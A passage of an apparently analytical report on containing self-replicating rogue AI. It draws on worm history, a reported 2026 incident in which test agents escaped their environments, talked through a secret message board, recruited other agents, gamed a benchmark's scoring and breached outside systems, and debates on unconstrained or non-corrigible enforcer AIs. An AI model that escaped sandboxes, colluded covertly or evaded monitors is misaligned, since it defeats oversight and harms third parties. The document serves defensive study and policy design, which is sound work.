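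The Working Group regarded its inability to clean infected computers as its biggest failure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million computers were still infected six years after the outbreak. They fitted a curve to the number of infections in each of 62 countries and found that the median decline after the peak was 37% a year. Countries with national clean-up centres did no better than the others.

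A decline of 37% a year means that about 0.13% of infections disappear per day. Enforcers would have to remove almost 80 times that share each day to shrink a lineage that doubles weekly. The quarantine of homes infected by Mirai shows that faster clean-up is possible. Asghari and colleagues suggest that internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its author had lost control of it. They think this was a mistake, because a computer still infected with Conficker was also open to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses infected by GameoverZeus, a newer network, also appeared in the Conficker data.

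### Welchia, a worm against a worm

If owners don't clean their computers, a self-spreading program could do it for them. Useful worms predate most harmful ones. In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto wrote worms that did harmless jobs on a local network, such as posting announcements. According to Moore, Shannon and claffy, researchers gave up this work once they realised how serious a malfunction could be.

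In August 2003, an unknown author released a worm called Welchia on the open internet. It got into Windows computers through a flaw that another worm, Blaster, had begun to exploit a week earlier. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and then searched for more computers. The search produced so much traffic that it disrupted some of the networks Welchia was cleaning, and network staff had to treat Welchia as one more infection.

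Welchia's author programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but nothing limited the number of copies or the traffic each one sent. It also repaired computers without their owners' consent. Capping this enforcer's copies and rate of activity would have reduced the congestion, but a slower Welchia would also have reached fewer computers before Blaster did.

### Detection delays in 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and made this public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

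The agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in OpenAI's shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's own alarms did not reveal that it was responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

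CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

In another case, on 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September.

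| Incident | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | start of attack, 11 July | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | start of attack, 11 July | OpenAI traces it to its agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | behaviour emerges, May | OpenAI traces the attack, 20 July | more than two months |
| Medicare portal | access, 18 June | OpenAI learns of it, August | 44 to 74 days |
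| Medicare portal | access, 18 June | government learns of it, 10 September | 84 days |

In the weekly doubling example, a 9-day delay would easily meet the 47-day deadline, but a delay like the one in the Medicare case could well be too long. If that lineage doubled every three days instead, the deadline would be about 16 days, and a 9-day delay would still meet it.

Delays could be longer than these with real replicators, because OpenAI owned the machines and could examine its own records. An enforcer looking for copies on rented servers abroad would have neither advantage. But a growing lineage attacks more and more targets, and any of them might raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did.

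Some of the delay was also avoidable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the guardrails the company uses in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own assessment of a test it didn't run at the time. If it is right, the response was slow more because of where OpenAI had switched monitoring on than because of limits on what monitoring can detect. The company's plans include more monitoring of the agents' written reasoning and a central team for incidents. The team may matter just as much as the monitoring, since the company had received earlier warnings and not acted on them.

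### Agents that recruited one another

OpenAI asked the outside groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board (Fortune, 2026). METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had already started those 700 agents, so the behaviour spread among them without any agent having to copy its weights. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, such recruits count as new units. Recruitment could be far quicker than replication, since a message takes seconds to send and an installation takes at least half an hour. An enforcer that looked only for unauthorised copies would miss recruitment.

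The agents were only partly comparable to a replicator population. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Either way, they were trying to complete a task, not earning money for servers or setting up copies to outlast the test. They could only have recruited other agents that OpenAI was running.

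### Where worms and AI agents differ

An AI replicator built on anything like today's models could not spread as fast as Slammer, which was 376 bytes long and fitted in a single packet. The larger Qwen model in the replication tests needs 119 gigabytes, about 300 million times as much, and would take over two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second. A replicator could avoid part of this delay by using a small conventional worm to seize machines and installing the model later. Defenders might then have only minutes to prevent the break-ins, but perhaps days to stop the seized machines from running working copies of the AI.

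Rogue AI would be harder to filter out if its copies varied. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm looked different, content filtering would work no better than blacklisting. In their Code Red simulation, defenders would then have 20 minutes to respond instead of 2 hours. AI agents could change the traffic that filters examine by writing new attack code for each target. Copies that run the same model would still share its weights, so a provider that could inspect the files on its own servers might recognise them when a network filter couldn't.

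Conficker's author also had to adapt the worm by hand, releasing five main versions in under five months. An AI lineage could rewrite its own code on every machine it runs on. Copies on television boxes could do little of this, but with copies on data-centre chips, defenders might face a new version every day instead of every month.

The 2026 incidents differed from a worm outbreak most in who controlled the hardware. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them all, however many had joined in, by shutting those computers down. This required no search or removal capacity, so the incidents provide evidence about detection delay but almost none about whether an enforcer with a fixed budget could eliminate a population of rogue AIs. If copies were running on other people's machines, thousands of separate owners and providers would have to act, and some would take years.

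## Must enforcers be as unconstrained as the systems they hunt?

An enforcer that needs permission for every step will probably lose to a rogue AI that copies itself quickly without asking. But that doesn't mean the enforcer must be free to copy itself, take over machines or spend without limit. Humans can give it its own data centres and help from the companies that own most of the world's AI chips, advantages a rogue AI lacks. The published case for unconstrained enforcers is short, and nobody has tested it.

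### Two AI weapons against a rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Two of the options he considers are AI systems.

The first, a hunter-killer AI that pursues the rogue across networks, would need the skill to hack into machines and stay there, the ability to beat an opponent that adapts, and either human control or values that reliably match human ones. Vermeer assumes the hacking skill is achievable, since the rogue would already have shown that an AI can have it. But he suspects the other two requirements are incompatible, because a hunter without the rogue's independence may be unable to compete with it. A second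 AI could act as a guardrail on the hunter, but it might restrict the hunter so much that the rogue wins.

The second option is "digital vermin", which Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist. Vermin would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and run useless calculations there, leaving less computing power for the rogue. They would have to modify themselves to settle on unfamiliar machines and to survive the rogue's attempts to delete them. Ideally they would have a kill switch for use after the crisis. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, partly because the rogue might discover it and use it to remove the vermin.

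He warns that both tools could escape control, have unintended consequences, or contain weaknesses that the rogue could exploit. Vermin without a working kill switch, for example, would be a second replicator. He calls both tools highly speculative but still thinks they are more likely to work than his other options. He also describes them as narrow tools with little or no agency, which is hard to reconcile with a hunter that must outwit an adaptive enemy or vermin that must evolve.

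In the model with a resource ceiling, vermin would work by taking up room. If they permanently hold V of the K places where a copy could run, the equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(1 − (N + V)/K) − h

and the peak number of new copies per day falls from rK/4 to r(K − V)²/(4K). With a ceiling of 100,000 copies and weekly doubling, vermin in half the places would reduce the peak from about 2,475 to about 620. Vermin in 80% of them would reduce it to about 99, which an enforcer that removes 100 copies a day could just exceed. This assumes that the rogue can't evict the vermin, and Vermeer is unsure about that. It also means that the owners of tens of thousands of machines would lose much of their use, probably without having agreed to it.

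### How good is the case for unconstrained hunters?

Gruetzemacher goes further than Vermeer and judges that an effective hunter-killer "will likely need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI". He makes this claim in a single sentence and doesn't support it with a model or experiment. He also peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

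An enforcer could be unconstrained in some ways and not in others. Being able to act without waiting for approval matters a lot, because if the rogue AI doubles every hour, the enforcer has to remove each copy within about an hour and a half. Being able to enter a machine without its owner's consent matters where owners don't cooperate, and the slow clean-up of the Conficker worm suggests that many wouldn't. The freedom to acquire computing power matters much less if humans supply enough of it in advance.

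Vermeer himself gives the main reason to doubt that hunters must be as unconstrained as rogues. A rogue would have to gather computing power from scattered devices whose defences worked against it, whereas a hunter could have whole data centres to itself. He thinks this advantage might make up for the constraints that keep the hunter under control, if more computing power makes an AI more capable.

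An enforcer can be tightly capped and still have far more computing power than its target. A cap of 1,000 H100s, for example, would give it at least 25 times the computing power of the household fleet that Anthropic's researchers modelled on Kimwolf. That cap would be less than 0.01% of the world's AI computing power, which matched more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But against a population with the 10,000 H100s in METR's benchmark, the same enforcer would have a tenth of its opponent's computing power. Even against the household fleet, being cleverer wouldn't by itself remove 133,000 copies from other people's devices.

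Gruetzemacher's own plan also reduces the need for an unconstrained hunter. He would use hunters mainly to finish off a rogue that humans had already contained, because hunters can't cut it off from servers and networks as quickly as a shutdown can. A rogue that has lost most of its servers and can't coordinate its copies is an easier target, so a slower and more closely supervised hunter might be enough. Vermeer suggests the opposite order, with AI tools first and network shutdowns afterwards to stop the rogue from spreading again. Gruetzemacher's order generally looks better for an enforcer on a fixed budget, because the shutdown leaves the enforcer with less to do.

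*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) is more pessimistic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Byrnes argues that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, because attack may be easier than defence, the good AGIs may have limited resources, and people may not trust them. He doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve this. He sees only drastic options left, including relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning humans could no longer correct them or shut them down.

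Byrnes's argument counts against caps, because a cap is one form of the distrust he describes. But his remedy requires people to be sure that an AGI is friendly before they give up control of it, and if they could be sure of that, they would have little reason to cap it.

### Does the side that grows fastest win?

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay, argues more broadly that restraint loses whatever the enforcer's design. It imagines a world where many people command powerful AGIs that follow orders and can improve themselves. It compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which the first to attack probably wins by hiding while it builds up its intelligence and weapons. The essay acknowledges good arguments that this isn't inevitable but considers it frighteningly likely.

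Applied to growth, the argument is that responsible people will hesitate to turn the world's industry over to defence, while the worst actors will readily use it for attack. Exponential growth would then favour whoever cares least about the consequences. The usual reply is that defenders can grow exponentially too. If both sides double at the same rate, their relative strength stays the same.

The disagreement depends partly on whether restraint delays the defenders' growth or prevents it. Suppose defenders start with 99 units of resources and attackers with 1, and either side can double its resources every month. If the defenders wait six months before they start doubling, the attackers reach 64 units in that time, and the defenders keep about 61% of the total from then on. If the defenders grow from the beginning but double only every two months, the attackers catch up after a little over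 13 months. If the defenders stay at 99 units, the attackers overtake them in the seventh month and have 4,096 units after a year.

A large head start can therefore make up for a long delay, but not if the defender stops for good. The argument that responsible actors hold back is a much bigger problem for a defender with a fixed cap than for one that is slow to start.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

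A more exact form of the claim that defenders can match attackers takes its name from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, as if playing second, so both players would be certain to win. That is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method.

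Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied this idea to AI in 2019. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence useful for many goals. If humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI, and each could copy what the AI does. On average they would keep 99%. Christiano presents the assumption less as a fact than as something alignment research should try to make true.

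A fixed cap makes it false for enforcers. A replicator's basic strategy is to use the machines it has to get more machines, and that is exactly what the cap forbids. If enforcers have fixed resources D, while a lineage starts with R and grows at rate r, the enforcers' share of the two is

D/(D + Re^(rt))

which falls towards zero however large D is at the start.

Enforcers face other obstacles besides the cap. They can't copy fraud or theft without becoming criminals themselves. If humans have to approve each strategy, enforcers can use only those that humans understand, and an AI that defers to human judgement will repeat human mistakes that an unaligned AI would avoid. Holding a lineage to a constant share of the world's resources also doesn't contain it, because a lineage that keeps its 1% will triple if those resources triple.

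But enforcers are only a small part of the defence. Cloud companies, device owners and governments own almost all of the world's computers, keep buying more, and aren't under the enforcers' cap. Christiano's assumption could therefore hold for society as a whole even though it fails for the enforcers, if society uses its resources before the lineage grows too large.

### A cap that grows with the world's computers

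Humans could also let the cap grow by setting it as a share of the world's AI compute. That total grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). A cap of 0.01% would have been about 1,500 H100s at the start of 2026 and would rise to about 5,000 by the start of 2027.

During an outbreak, this would hardly help. If removal capacity starts at h and grows at rate g, and the lineage grows faster than that, the escape threshold rises from h/r to

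h/(r − g)

If an enforcer's cap starts at 100 removals a day and doubles every seven months, its threshold against a lineage that doubles weekly is about 1,040 copies, compared with about 1,010 for a fixed cap. The lineage doubles about 30 times while the cap doubles once. The enforcer would eventually win from any starting point only if the lineage took seven months or longer to double.

A cap set as a share is more useful over the years between outbreaks, because it keeps pace with the resource ceiling. Suppose that enforcers may use a share s of world compute, that replicators could get hold of at most a share k, and that each removal takes as much compute as one copy uses in m days. Enforcers can then remove copies faster than any population below the ceiling can grow if

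s > rkm/4

World compute cancels out of this condition because it scales both sides equally. If replicators could get 1% of world compute and each removal took ten copy-days, enforcers would need about 0.25% of world compute against weekly doubling, 1.7% against daily doubling and 42% against hourly doubling. These inputs are hypothetical, but they suggest that giving enforcers a share of world compute could work against slow replicators and would be politically absurd against the fastest.

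Even 0.25% of the world's AI compute is about 37,000 H100s, nearly four times METR's benchmark for a dangerous rogue population. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, thinks the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so 0.25% of the total would be at least 0.5% of what those laboratories use between them.

The condition also assumes that compute limits removals, rather than the number of people available to approve them, which doesn't double every seven months. The size of the cap would be uncertain too, because the world total relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder. The 90% range for annual growth is 2.7 to 4.1 times, and after two years the caps at those two rates would differ by a factor of 2.3.

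A constant share would limit an enforcer's power relative to everyone else's, which helps if the fear is that it might take over. But the number of computers it could wrongly wipe in a day would still more than triple every year.

### Making the world harder to spread through

Humans can also lower the growth rate or the resource ceiling without making enforcers more powerful. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that a rogue AI would need to function worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. They are listed in rough order of how much harm shutting them down would do. Some of them alone would be enough for a rogue AI to survive locally. Robots and factories probably matter only for a system that must operate without human workers, so containing anything like today's models would mostly involve the other three.

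| Measure | What it lowers | Reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening machines | growth rate and ceiling | machines whose owners take part | continual work for millions of owners |
| Controlling advanced chips | ceiling, over months or years | data-centre chips, not household devices | tracking, inspection and limits on trade |
| Closing cloud accounts | number of copies and ceiling | at most about 71% of AI compute | innocent customers cut off by mistake |
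| Shutting data centres | number of copies and ceiling | sites that authorities control | loss of everything else the sites run |
| Shutting networks | growth rate, but also removals | most traffic, never all of it | severe harm to the economy and public safety |

Hardening means making machines more difficult to break into or misuse. For ordinary computers this mostly means patches, passwords and extra layers of defence, which also multiply the number of attacks a target can withstand. For robots and power stations, Gruetzemacher wants protections that rest on physical and mathematical limits, so that even a much cleverer AI can't get round them. A robot's hardware might stop working unless it regularly received cryptographic permission from humans. A power station might have a manual shutdown that no hacker could block, and need two people on site to restart it.

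He thinks such measures are politically easier than slowing AI development, but accepts that a full programme would need significant resources and that it is unclear who could run it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that good enough defences would also work against a dangerous AI that a state, company or criminal had ordered to attack. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends "analogue-resilience" measures as well as defensive AI. Backups that don't depend on computers wouldn't stop a replicator from spreading, but they would reduce the damage from an attack and from any shutdown that followed.

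To control advanced chips, governments would need to know where they are. They could monitor shipments, check inventories, require chips that report their location, and act against smuggling. The stock is growing so fast that rules for new chips alone would cover about 70% of the world's AI compute after a year. But METR's benchmark population would need less than 0.07% of the world total, so a government that tracked 99.9% of all chips would still miss enough to run it. These controls also wouldn't reach a lineage running on television boxes.

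Cloud companies could act much faster. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If copies were spread in proportion and the five companies could recognise them all, closing their accounts would remove 71% of the lineage at once. A lineage that doubled weekly would regain its old size in about 12 days if it had room elsewhere, but losing access to the five companies would lower its ceiling from 100,000 copies to 29,000 and its peak growth from about 2,475 new copies a day to about 720. Against a lineage at its ceiling, that would help enforcers as much as raising their cap to 3.4 times its level. The real effect would be smaller, since the companies would miss some copies and a lineage that expected to be cut off would avoid them.

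If the companies can't tell which customers are rogue, authorities could shut whole data centres. Gruetzemacher counts shutting a single site among the mildest responses. He expects the response to escalate suddenly after that, because a system that has spread past one data centre has probably spread to many, and authorities might then have to shut sites indiscriminately. He suggests doing this only once the rogue is causing roughly as much damage as the shutdown would. By then a fast lineage could have moved to consumer devices, where closing data centres wouldn't affect it.

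Vermeer also considers destroying hardware with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons exploded in space. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100. Metal-sided buildings can weaken the pulse tenfold, and the main targets, large computing sites, may be among the best shielded. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. He concludes that this approach may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a region would usually be better.

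### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet, none of which would work completely. Large networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the backbone providers withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of those providers are probably outside the United States.

Governments could instead shut the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, and nine of those are based in the United States, so this might be easier to arrange. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the addresses expired. Vermeer points out that a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist for people's convenience.

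The third way is to disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect them all in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though some of it would find other routes. The disruption would harm banks, emergency services and power-grid control systems as well as the rogue AI.

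All three methods would only contain the rogue, and Vermeer notes that humans would then have to organise its removal without the internet. Losing the internet could cancel much of the benefit for a capped enforcer. If a shutdown reduces both growth and removals by 90%, the escape threshold stays the same and everything happens ten times more slowly. The extra time would still help if engineers used it to develop a patch. To change the threshold, enforcers would need a way to reach copies without the public internet, such as private links to the main data centres or technicians on site with the right tools.

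## How could an enforcer's budget be raised in an emergency and lowered again?

Humans could agree in advance on a surge rule that raises an enforcer's budget cap for a limited time when a stated trigger occurs. The rule has to work within days, because a rogue AI lineage keeps growing while people decide. The increase also has to end without relying on the enforcer to give anything back. Apparently nobody has adopted such a rule for AI enforcers, but plans for AI emergencies and older arrangements for emergency powers and spending suggest how one could work.

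### The parts of a surge rule

| Part | Question | A reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What evidence raises the cap? | an independent estimate that the population has reached the escape threshold |
| Size | How far does it rise? | enough to clear the population by a set date, with a margin |
| Release | Does the enforcer get compute, copies or permissions? | whichever is limiting removals |
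| Approval | Who decides? | someone who doesn't run the enforcer |
| Expiry | When does the surge end? | on a fixed date, unless humans renew it |
| Return | How do people know it has ended? | from the suppliers' records, not the enforcer's |

Extra compute is the easiest to take back, because its supplier can switch it off. Extra copies are harder to take back, though under Blycha and colleagues' scheme, revoking one copy's credential would also revoke the credentials of every copy descended from it. Permissions are the hardest, because an enforcer allowed to enter private machines for two weeks could learn passwords or change settings, and it would still know the passwords and the settings would stay changed after the permission ended.

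An emergency budget increase speeds up the removal of rogue AI only if it adds more of whatever is limiting removals. If human review is the slowest step, for example, more compute won't help.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a distinction from intelligence work that could help decide when to raise an enforcer's budget. Indicators are behaviours that would in theory signal a loss of control, such as scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals). Indications are documented evidence that those behaviours are happening. Indicators could justify closer monitoring, but raising the budget should probably require indications, because it gives an AI system more power.

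When a surge expires, the cap should return to its base level, not to zero. US government agencies generally have to stop operating when their funding lapses and Congress hasn't agreed on more, according to the Congressional Research Service. If an enforcer had to shut down in the same way, a replicator could wait for that to happen.

### How large does a surge have to be?

Suppose enforcers find a lineage of 525 copies that doubles every 7 days, and their base cap allows 40 removals a day. The lineage is already above the escape threshold, which is about 404 copies at that cap. It gains about 52 copies a day before removals, so a surge to 53 removals a day would be just enough to contain it if the surge began at once.

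If approval takes 14 days and the enforcers keep removing 40 copies a day in the meantime, the population reaches about 888, and they must then remove more than 88 a day to shrink it. If it takes 28 days, the population reaches about 2,340, and they must remove about 232 a day.

Those figures only stop the growth. To clear N copies within T days, enforcers need

rN/(1 − e^(−rT))

removals a day. The table uses this formula for a surge that lasts 14 days. The last column counts only removals beyond the 40 a day that the base cap already covers.

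| Approval takes | Copies by then | Removals a day to stop growth | Removals a day to clear in 14 days | Extra removals in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no time | 525 | 52 | 69 | 410 |
| 7 days | 646 | 64 | 85 | 630 |
| 14 days | 888 | 88 | 117 | 1,080 |
| 28 days | 2,340 | 232 | 309 | 3,770 |

Four weeks of deliberation make the necessary surge about nine times as large. People who delay because they worry about giving an enforcer too much power may therefore have to give it far more later.

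If the rule fixes the surge in advance at S removals a day, approval has to arrive within

t = (1/r) ln((S − h)/(rN₀ − h))

days, where N₀ is the number of copies when someone asks for the surge and h is the base capacity. A surge to 200 removals a day leaves about 26 days in this example. A surge to 400 leaves only 8 days more. If the lineage doubles every 3 days instead, a surge to 200 leaves about 3 days, and if it doubles daily, 200 is too few from the start.

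A surge can also end too early. Suppose it begins after 14 days and raises capacity to 100 removals a day. It would clear the 888 copies in about 21 days. If it lasts only 14 days, about 520 copies remain, almost exactly as many as when the enforcers started, and the lineage grows again.

Before lowering the cap, people should compare the remaining population with the base escape threshold. A sensible target would be half the threshold, or about 202 copies. Enforcers could then return to 40 removals a day and clear the rest in a week.

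### How long would approval take?

Nobody knows how long it would take to approve a larger budget in a real outbreak. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and that governments track compute and consider requiring developers to report incidents.

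They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. This warning describes the escape threshold, and it is a reason to arrange the emergency budget increase before an outbreak.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also found international negotiations too slow. The scenario did not include a self-replicating AI, and the exercises produced officials' impressions rather than measurements.

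*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response. Timing each decision in similar exercises could give designers of a surge rule at least a rough figure for the delay, t.

Governments can negotiate some of the terms before an emergency. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis. It cites an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on certain refrigerant gases, which negotiators had ready years before it was politically possible to adopt. China is extending its emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond, recover) to advanced AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests using methods from AI companies' safety policies for the prevention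 and warning phases, such as testing models before release and planning safeguards in tiers. A surge rule for an enforcer's budget could also use tiers, with each level of the cap tied to an estimate of the rogue AI population.

### Automatic release or human judgement?

Releasing extra resources automatically avoids the wait for human approval, but it gives them to an AI system on the basis of an alarm alone. A compromise is to release a small amount automatically and require human approval for the rest.

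In the example, suppose the rule immediately raises capacity from 40 to 55 removals a day, which allows at most 210 extra removals over 14 days. When humans then decide what to do next, the population has fallen to about 434 copies instead of reaching 888. If the first count was too low and there were really 656 copies, the increase would be too small to shrink the population, but it would still give humans more time to respond, because there would be about 960 copies after 14 days instead of about 1,410.

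Gruetzemacher would make the choice depend on the kind of incident. His classification, which builds on one in *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), separates accidents from incidents involving adversaries. In an accident, systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, and separating them stops the trouble. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions that people can quickly reset. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range.

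Against an adversary that adapts to the response, he recommends escalation through a series of increasingly severe steps, which increasingly senior people authorise. Each step stays in place until they verify that relaxing it is safe. He borrows the idea from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, but uses it more to keep the response proportionate than to send signals.

| Class | Limits on infrastructure | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against adversaries |
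|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none beyond a single data centre | kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | closer monitoring, targeted isolation, countermeasure AI |
| 1 | significant restrictions | emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks | network shutdowns, denial of compute, international response |
| 2 | widespread emergency shutdown | simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | shutdown of power and production |

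A replicator counts as an adversary in this scheme, so removing it would need authorised escalation. But the reason for deliberation is weakest in Class 0, where he lists countermeasure AI, though a footnote puts the AI tools that Vermeer proposes in Class 1. His main objection to automatic triggers concerns Class 2, where a false alarm could be catastrophic. A false alarm that led to 15 extra removals a day for a fortnight would be a much smaller mistake. He also allows automatic triggers with extreme thresholds for cases where people have lost the ability to act.

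A fail-safe design works less well for surge rules than for circuit-breakers. Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to disconnect the system if someone tampers with them. The equivalent for a surge rule is to leave the enforcer at its base cap, but a replicator could then prevent the surge by sabotaging the trigger. People would therefore need a way to release the extra resources by hand.

True circuit-breakers could reduce the need for a surge. Suppose cloud companies automatically delayed new accounts without proof of identity, and this halved the lineage's growth rate. The 525 copies would then gain 26 a day at first, and the enforcers' ordinary 40 daily removals would reduce them to about 240 in two weeks. Honest customers would have to wait, but no AI system would gain any power. It is unknown whether such a delay would halve growth, and it would do little against copies on stolen television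 boxes.

### Temporary powers in Rome and after

The Roman Republic had an early rule for giving one person extra power in an emergency and taking it back afterward. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, the ordinary chief executives, to appoint a dictator, though a consul couldn't appoint himself. The dictator's term lasted at most six months and couldn't be renewed, and he depended on the Senate for money. About 90 men held the office over some 300 years, and none overstayed. Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title without the six-month limit, when no one was strong enough to enforce it.

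For enforcers, the ban on appointing oneself is probably more useful than the six-month limit. Whoever operates an enforcer shouldn't also approve its temporary budget increase, and the compute should stay under the control of someone who can withhold it. A term that nobody can renew is risky because a rogue AI lineage may outlast it.

A 2004 proposal by an American legal scholar, made after the attacks of September 2001, would allow emergency powers to be renewed but make renewal progressively harder. The executive could use the powers alone for one week, or two if the legislature wasn't sitting. A simple majority could then extend them for two or three months. Further extensions would need 60% of the vote for two more months, 70% for the next two and 80% from then on. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and have immediate access to all documents.

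The rising majorities would give a government reason to be careful from the start, because it would need its opponents' votes in three months. After an emergency ends, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall only gradually, on the same timetable, so a government couldn't let the powers lapse and then immediately declare another emergency with 51% of the vote. A surge rule without this feature would allow one short surge after another.

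By contrast, a deadline does little if it is easy to extend. Israel's parliament has to renew its state of emergency every year, but Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how renewal there became routine.

For enforcers, the timetable would have to run in weeks. Requiring a larger majority for each extension also makes the emergency budget depend on people's patience rather than on the number of rogue copies. A campaign like the earlier example, which took nearly 600 days to clear 100,000 copies, would need 80% support for most of that time, so just over a fifth of the voters could end it while it was working.

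The proposal assumes that the government will survive the danger, as it would survive terrorism, and is mainly meant to stop the government from becoming too strong afterwards. It therefore suits small outbreaks of rogue AI better than one that might outgrow every response. Its author took seriously the objection that officials will declare more emergencies once they have a procedure for doing so.

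### Emergency money

Legislatures usually pay for emergencies with supplementary appropriations, which add money to a budget during the year. They can set the amount to suit almost any emergency. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), the US totals were $26 billion after the 2001 attacks and more than $5.4 trillion in response to COVID-19. But the money isn't available until the legislature votes to approve each supplement.

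In 2007 the US Defense Department asked for $189.3 billion for its wars. By mid-November Congress had approved $16.8 billion, and it agreed on a further $70 billion only in December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Long Can the Defense Department Finance FY2008 Operations*, the Army could have kept operating until around the start of February by using money meant for later in the year. Army leaders complained that moving money around disrupted their work for months.

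An enforcer with a daily cap has no such reserve. If the cap were annual, 40 removals a day would become 14,600 a year. Clearing the 525 copies in 14 days takes about 970 removals, or 24 days' worth. An enforcer that rents its compute could therefore handle this outbreak by spending some of its annual budget early, without anyone raising the total. But the budget might already be spent if a second outbreak came in December, and a malfunctioning enforcer could do as much damage in a week as the cap allows for the whole year.

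Ordinary budget approval is even slower. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* reports that since the 1977 budget year, temporary spending laws have funded agencies for an average of 118 days before Congress finished a year's budget. A lineage that doubles weekly would double almost 17 times in that period. Agencies keep running on this temporary money, much as an enforcer would keep running on its base cap.

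The closest precedent for a surge rule may be the Feed and Forage Act, a law older than the American Civil War. It lets the armed forces sign certain contracts before Congress has provided the money. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 41*, limits the exception in four ways:

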